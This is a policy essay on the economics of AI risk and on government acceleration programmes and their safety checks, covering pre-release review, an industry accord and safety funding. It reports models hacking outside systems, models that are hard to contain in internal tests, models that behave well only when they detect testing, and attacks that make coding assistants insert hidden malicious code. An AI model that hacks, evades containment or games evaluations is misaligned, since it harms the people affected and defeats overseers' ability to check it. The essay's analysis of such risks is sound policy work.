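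A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer. Society should keep using the AI until the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this case.

If each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, the multiple takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are 55 times as rich, and the chance that AI has killed everyone is one in three. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the growth rate divided by the risk is 5, and the multiple is already above that, so society should stop at once.

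The answer also changes sharply if extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. Economists measure this rate with γ (gamma), which is 1 in the example above. With a γ of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, society uses the AI for only four and a half years, gets 57 per cent richer and accepts a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

In this model, acceleration doesn't necessarily change how much risk people should accept. If a programme doubled both the growth rate and the yearly risk, society would reach a given level of consumption in half the time with the same total risk. A programme makes things worse if it raises yearly risk by a larger proportion than growth, which critics expect when safety research falls behind.

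In the second model the whole risk comes at once, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, wellbeing has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, which makes medicine a stronger reason than general growth for taking risks with AI.

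Jones assumes that nothing lowers the risk while people wait. If safety research does lower it, waiting may be the best choice even for people who want AI eventually.

### How long to wait

Suppose the risk of disaster would be 10 per cent if a company launched a powerful AI today, and that preparation reduces it at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year. Each year of delay costs 1 per cent of the population, people whom the AI would have saved. The total loss after waiting t years is:

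0.1 × e^(−0.2t) + 0.01t

The first part is the remaining risk, and the second is the harm from waiting. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would lead to as many deaths as it prevented, which is after about 3.5 years. In the table, only one input changes at a time.

| Change | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 5% |
| Waiting costs 0.1% a year | 15 years | 0.5% |
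| Risk today is 50% | 11.5 years | 5% |
| Risk today is 2% | None | 2% |
| Risk falls by 5% a year | None | 10% |
| Risk falls by 40% a year | 3.5 years | 2.5% |

All of these inputs are illustrative and disputed. Expert estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from zero to almost 100 per cent, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Nobody has measured how fast preparation reduces the risk. People who are optimistic about safety research also don't always want a longer delay.

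The loss from waiting is easier to check. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. A loss of 1 per cent would therefore require AI to prevent more deaths than occur. A loss of 0.1 per cent would require it to prevent about one death in eight, which would still be an extraordinary achievement.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying

Bostrom, who co-developed the race model, uses a similar calculation to argue that long delays are rarely worthwhile. He compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, they might live for about 1,400. Launching it at once would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

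People can also wait for AI to become safer. In the basic model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year justifies a delay of about eight months. Bostrom's formula gives no delay for the example above, in which a 10 per cent risk falls at a continuous rate of 20 per cent.

The main reason is that Bostrom gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, so 2.5 per cent of the population dies during a year's delay. That rate is much too high for a short delay, because most people are far from the end of their lives. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out at 0.75 per cent of the population a year, and putting that into the formula gives a delay of about five and a half years. The correction matters less for delays of several decades, since more of today's population would be old by then.

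Bostrom advises developing the AI quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn most once they had the finished system to test. This supports faster development only if developers do pause, and competitors a few months behind would make the pause hard to maintain.

The calculation counts only people alive now. In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers objected that people today also care about humanity's future, and that AI could lead to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only living people as the whole of ethics, and that governments do favour living citizens over distant generations. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating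 AI and calls that position abhorrent.

If future generations count as much as people alive today, deaths during a delay matter far less than extinction. The main drawback of waiting is then that something else might destroy civilisation first, and the risk of that may well be 0.1 per cent a year or less. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes this approach and still finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AGI could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

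### Speeding up protection instead

Bostrom proposed differential development in 2002, meaning speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research would. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly distinguishes slowing science from directing effort to goals other than accelerating it.

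In the timing example, if safety research reduced the risk at a rate of 40 per cent a year instead of 20, the best delay would still be 3.5 years, but the risk at launch would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent. In his 2025 paper *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones argued that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified even without counting future generations. In the United States that would be about $300 billion, or 60 times the Genesis Mission's commitments.

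It is hard to decide which programmes are protective. Public compute is difficult to classify as a whole, because the same chips can train a hacking agent or test one for flaws. But the government chooses which projects get computing time, so it can classify each one. A machine like Isambard-AI is too small to advance frontier AI much, and the government could make it more protective, without buying more chips, by reserving a share of its time for safety testing and vaccine research.

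Data-centre permits are much harder to sort, because once the site opens, the company decides what to run there and can move work between sites to get round a condition on any one of them. A government could make its help depend on the company's safety practices everywhere, but it would need enough inspectors to check. If Irving is right that superintelligence will arrive in two to three years, a large data centre that starts construction now may open too late to make it arrive sooner. The data centre could still affect how many copies of the system run and how soon its successors arrive.

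Defensive research is the easiest to classify, but even there some results can help attackers. In 2022 researchers at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed the goal of a model that normally avoided toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Attackers can also use software that finds security flaws. Other defensive work, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases or improving hospital ventilation, gives attackers almost no help.

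AI safety research can also speed up frontier AI development. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A funder who wants to improve safety without speeding up development should prefer work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as independent tests for deception by AI models or ways to check another country's training runs.

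## What safety checks the programmes contain

An acceleration programme can check the people who use its computers and data, the models they build and the research they do. The table compares four programmes. The EU gigafactories have no users yet, so their column is based on the EU's AI Act, which applies wherever a company trains its model.

| Check | Genesis Mission | NAIRR | AIRR | EU gigafactories |
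|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are users vetted? | Yes, outside users especially | Must be based in the US; reviewers assess each project | Must do the work in Britain; reviewers assess each project | Depends on contracts still to come |
| Are models tested for dangerous abilities? | Not required by the founding order | No general rule | No general rule | Required for the most capable models |
| Is dangerous research screened? | Federal biology rules | Federal biology rules, if federally funded | Funders' general research rules | Existing law only |
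| Who can stop a project? | Energy Department | NSF, or whoever lends the computer | Science department and UKRI | The operator; the Commission can also order a risky model off the market |
| What is published? | Project lists, but not the company agreements | Project summaries | An evaluation of use and benefits | Winners due in early 2027 |

The missing model tests matter little for most public computing grants. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which is about 7 million hours on one H100 chip at typical efficiency. AIRR's largest Gateway grant provides 1/700 of that computing time. Isambard-AI would need almost two months to reach the threshold, but a gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would need three days.

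Small projects can still be useful for safety. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used NAIRR to show how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. NAIRR has supported more than 600 teams. None of the four programmes appears to have published how many projects it refused or stopped on safety grounds.

### What the Genesis order requires and omits

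Most of the safeguards in the Genesis order concern secrecy and computer security. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), lists four. The Energy Department must follow the rules on classified information, secure its supply chain, meet federal cybersecurity standards, and control access to data through "uniform and stringent" procedures, with strong vetting of outside users.

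These rules should make it harder for a spy to steal data or a model. They do much less to prevent harm when a properly vetted scientist discovers something dangerous by accident and publishes it. The order also did not specify who could use the platform or how the department would vet them.

Sokhansanj and Arnold expect oversight to get harder as the platform grows. If a company's scientist used a federal model or dataset but did the laboratory work with private money, federal research rules might not apply. The order couldn't have closed this gap by itself, because an executive order can't create new legal powers.

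*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes increasing oversight as AI takes over more of the research, with firm limits on what AI systems may decide alone. The paper concerns a much more ambitious project than Genesis, but its proposal would also suit automated laboratories. A robot that chooses its own alloy recipes needs little supervision, but one that chooses how to modify microbes should probably need a person's approval for some experiments, even if it has to sit idle overnight.

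### Biology rules that came late

Genesis began while the government was still rewriting its rules on dual-use biology, meaning research whose results can be used for good or harm. President Trump ordered three changes in May 2025, and all three were overdue when he launched Genesis that November.

| Task | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for screening DNA orders | August 2025 | Issued 5 November 2026, taking effect in stages until October 2027 |
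| New policy on dangerous biological research | September 2025 | Approved 20 July 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | November 2025 | No sign of one |

The July policy replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. It also adds independent assessments of risky projects, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It calls for monitoring the dangers of AI in biology but doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

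Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. Even some who wanted tighter rules feared its vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). This could slow harmless work too, because cautious universities may drop any project that might fall under the ban.

Under the November policy, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers and check orders for dangerous sequences, which used to be voluntary. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it but thought people could get round the minimum length for screening. The rules don't cover machines already in laboratories, and Endy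 doubted the standards agency, NIST, would get enough money to do all the work in time.

The biggest gap is privately funded research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the system as workable and recommends that Congress extend it to all buyers. Suppliers may screen everyone anyway to avoid running two ordering systems, but a supplier that wants customers who dislike screening is not legally required to screen them.

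### Nuclear weapons work at Livermore

Seven of the first 26 Genesis challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026). Some are protective, such as detecting smuggled nuclear material or tracing the source of a bomb's material. Others would help maintain and modernise American weapons, for example by searching old test records or getting new designs into production faster.

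None of the programmes would let AI launch a weapon. Herbert Lin of Stanford, who studies nuclear and cyber policy, said nobody in the military or the White House was proposing that. He worried more that officials might treat AI as an oracle when trying to work out whether an attack had happened.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fears that AI could miss a hazard when it helps write safety plans for work with explosives or radioactive material. It also fears that managers could use AI to run more experiments than a building can safely handle. The laboratory plans to spend about 89 per cent of its 2027 budget on nuclear weapons activities, and in July 2026 it said it would lead 10 Phase I Genesis projects and join 19 others. The group wants the laboratory to disclose each project's funding, location and links to weapons work.

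At the standard Phase I rates, the 10 projects would receive at most $7.5 million, which is tiny for a laboratory that spends over $3 billion a year. Many of the projects are in basic physics, materials and computing, although the same staff and machines may also serve weapons research. The seven challenges are a larger concern because classified work on them could expand without the public seeing the results.

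Tri-Valley CAREs says the department and the laboratory accept that AI systems need human oversight and careful validation. Neither answered Scientific American's request for comment. "Human oversight" could mean an engineer repeating a safety calculation or a manager glancing at a summary, so the promise is hard to judge until the department publishes what its staff must check.

### From 90 days to 30

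Genesis checks would not cover most frontier models, because companies build them on their own computers. Governments can test those models before developers release them, which is called pre-release review. President Biden's 2023 order made developers of the most powerful models share safety test results, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Trump's administration changed its approach after Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos model, which could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, in April 2026. By May officials had drafted an order that included a 90-day review of models before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the review mandatory, while PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls it voluntary. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, saying the order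 could weaken America's lead.

Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. His adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had secured the shorter 30-day window and voluntary terms while others pushed for compulsory review, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

Under the order, agencies develop a secret test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Finally, the government and the developer choose "trusted partners", such as operators of essential services, that can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

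Several news reports said that the 30 days came before public release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, counts them from the planned release to trusted partners, so the government could have longer before the public gets the model. It also rules out using this part of the order to create a licensing system. That part covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify for review.

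The White House called the order "the right balance between innovation and national security". PPC Land reported that two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also saw some value in it. Matthew Ferren expected the leading American companies to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later, and Vinh Nguyen thought early access would let officials see what the companies were building. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review and that the order gave no clear guidance on how to handle any threats uncovered, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

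The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order came with no new money and that 30 days might be too short to find some risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role because the agency's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch mistakes.

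The agencies finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published, and the White House had mostly left open-source developers out of its previews (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

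Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify keeping secret the rules for choosing trusted partners or handling a dangerous result. The government also hasn't published how many models it has reviewed, so outsiders can't tell whether the scheme has prevented anything.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could act without the companies' consent when the Commerce Department's licence demand led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable. Every developer then had a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary review, but could not know in advance which test result would lead to a ban.

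### The September accord

A series of accidents prompted the next push for safety. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, stop them from hacking, hire outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review the results. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

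Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

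The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitment on boards is weaker still, because the companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the committee meetings by the end of January (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

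These are small steps, but outsiders can check some of them. By January they should know whether each company has hired an auditor, even if they can't tell whether the auditor is any good.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found the stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

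OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make the model safe.

These views come from people with inside knowledge, although the report doesn't give the share of staff who hold them or the test results behind them. They expose a weakness in the June order, which ties its review period to a planned release. If a company uses thousands of copies of a model for its own research but never releases it, the 30-day review period never starts. The accord is better designed for this case because its internal controls are meant to apply to models that the public never sees.

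### Britain pays for both

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a package that funds both security and the country's AI industry. It is adding £120 million to the AI Security Institute's budget and £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies. Another £165 million is for defence against biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Of this, £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and monitor such threats, and £65 million for disease surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory up to £200 million in AI credits.

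Another £70 million will fund a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in essential services, and £60 million will improve the country's cyber defences. These projects speed up the use of AI while making attacks harder, which makes them an example of differential development. The biosecurity laboratory will need its own safeguards because a model that recognises dangerous pathogens could also help someone make them. The credits will also make a public safety body dependent on two of the companies whose products may create the threat.

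The table compares this safety funding with spending on acceleration. Britain's acceleration total of about £3.8 billion consists of £560 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, £180 million for procurement, £1.1 billion for chips and up to £2 billion for public computing. Some of these sums may overlap, and they cover different periods.

| What counts as safety | Safety | Acceleration | Safety per 100 spent on acceleration |
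|---|---|---|---|
| UK: new money for the AI Security Institute | £120 million | £3.8 billion | £3 |
| UK: the institute plus biological and cyber defence | £415 million | £3.8 billion | £11 |
| US: the federal AI testing body's 2024 budget | Up to $10 million | $5 billion for Genesis | $0.20 |

The British ratio more than triples if biological and cyber defence count as AI safety. The American figure is the least reliable of the three because it compares one year's budget for a small office with agencies' commitments to Genesis, and omits biosecurity, university research on safety and the NSA's secret testing. But even if the true American total were 20 times as high, it would be only $4 for every $100.

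A government can have a low ratio without neglecting safety, because testing a model costs far less than training one. A better measure is whether the testers have enough staff and computing to examine each important model before its release. Before the October package, the British institute had about £66 million a year, which pays for a serious team but is less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day.

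### Conditions on public support

Governments could get more safety from the money they already spend by attaching conditions to it.

The simplest measure would be to reserve public computing time for safety research. A tenth of Isambard-AI's capacity is about 4.8 million GPU-hours a year, worth roughly $12 million at $2.50 an hour. Britain has already promised its AI Security Institute priority on public machines, and NAIRR favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI in its first call in 2024. The main objection is that applicants would relabel ordinary projects as safety research. Reviewers could limit this by naming specific problems, such as detecting deception by models, and releasing any unused hours to other researchers. Promises of computing power also need checking. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but it dissolved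 the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much.

A government could also make testing a condition of large grants, cheap power or federal land. Spending €40 million on testing at each gigafactory would add about 1 per cent to the average cost of one. American biology offers a good precedent. Since the 1970s, universities that take NIH money for genetic engineering have had to follow NIH safety guidelines in all such work, including privately funded projects. A similar rule for AI would cover all of a company's data centres. But the richest developers could refuse the help, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

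Incident reporting would cost even less, since companies already investigate their own serious failures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI, proposed that NIST specify which security incidents companies must always report. A California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Companies fear that a report will become evidence in court, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. American aviation partly addresses this kind of fear by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't punish anyone, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. An AI scheme could protect prompt reports in the same way without protecting companies that hide incidents.

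Independent audit is the hardest safety check to do well. Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Another auditor made a similar call for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). Both sell audits and could benefit from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but the worry is reasonable. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and the board now costs about $400 million a year. AI would need a much smaller board because it has only a handful of frontier developers.

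The Federation of American Scientists would instead have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models for the NSA. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't rely on AI companies for income. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, under which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal officials decide whether to approve them. Adding an assessor would take time, though, and 30 days is already short. The centres also get much of their money from the Defense Department, which Trump has told to make the most advanced models widely available to its staff.
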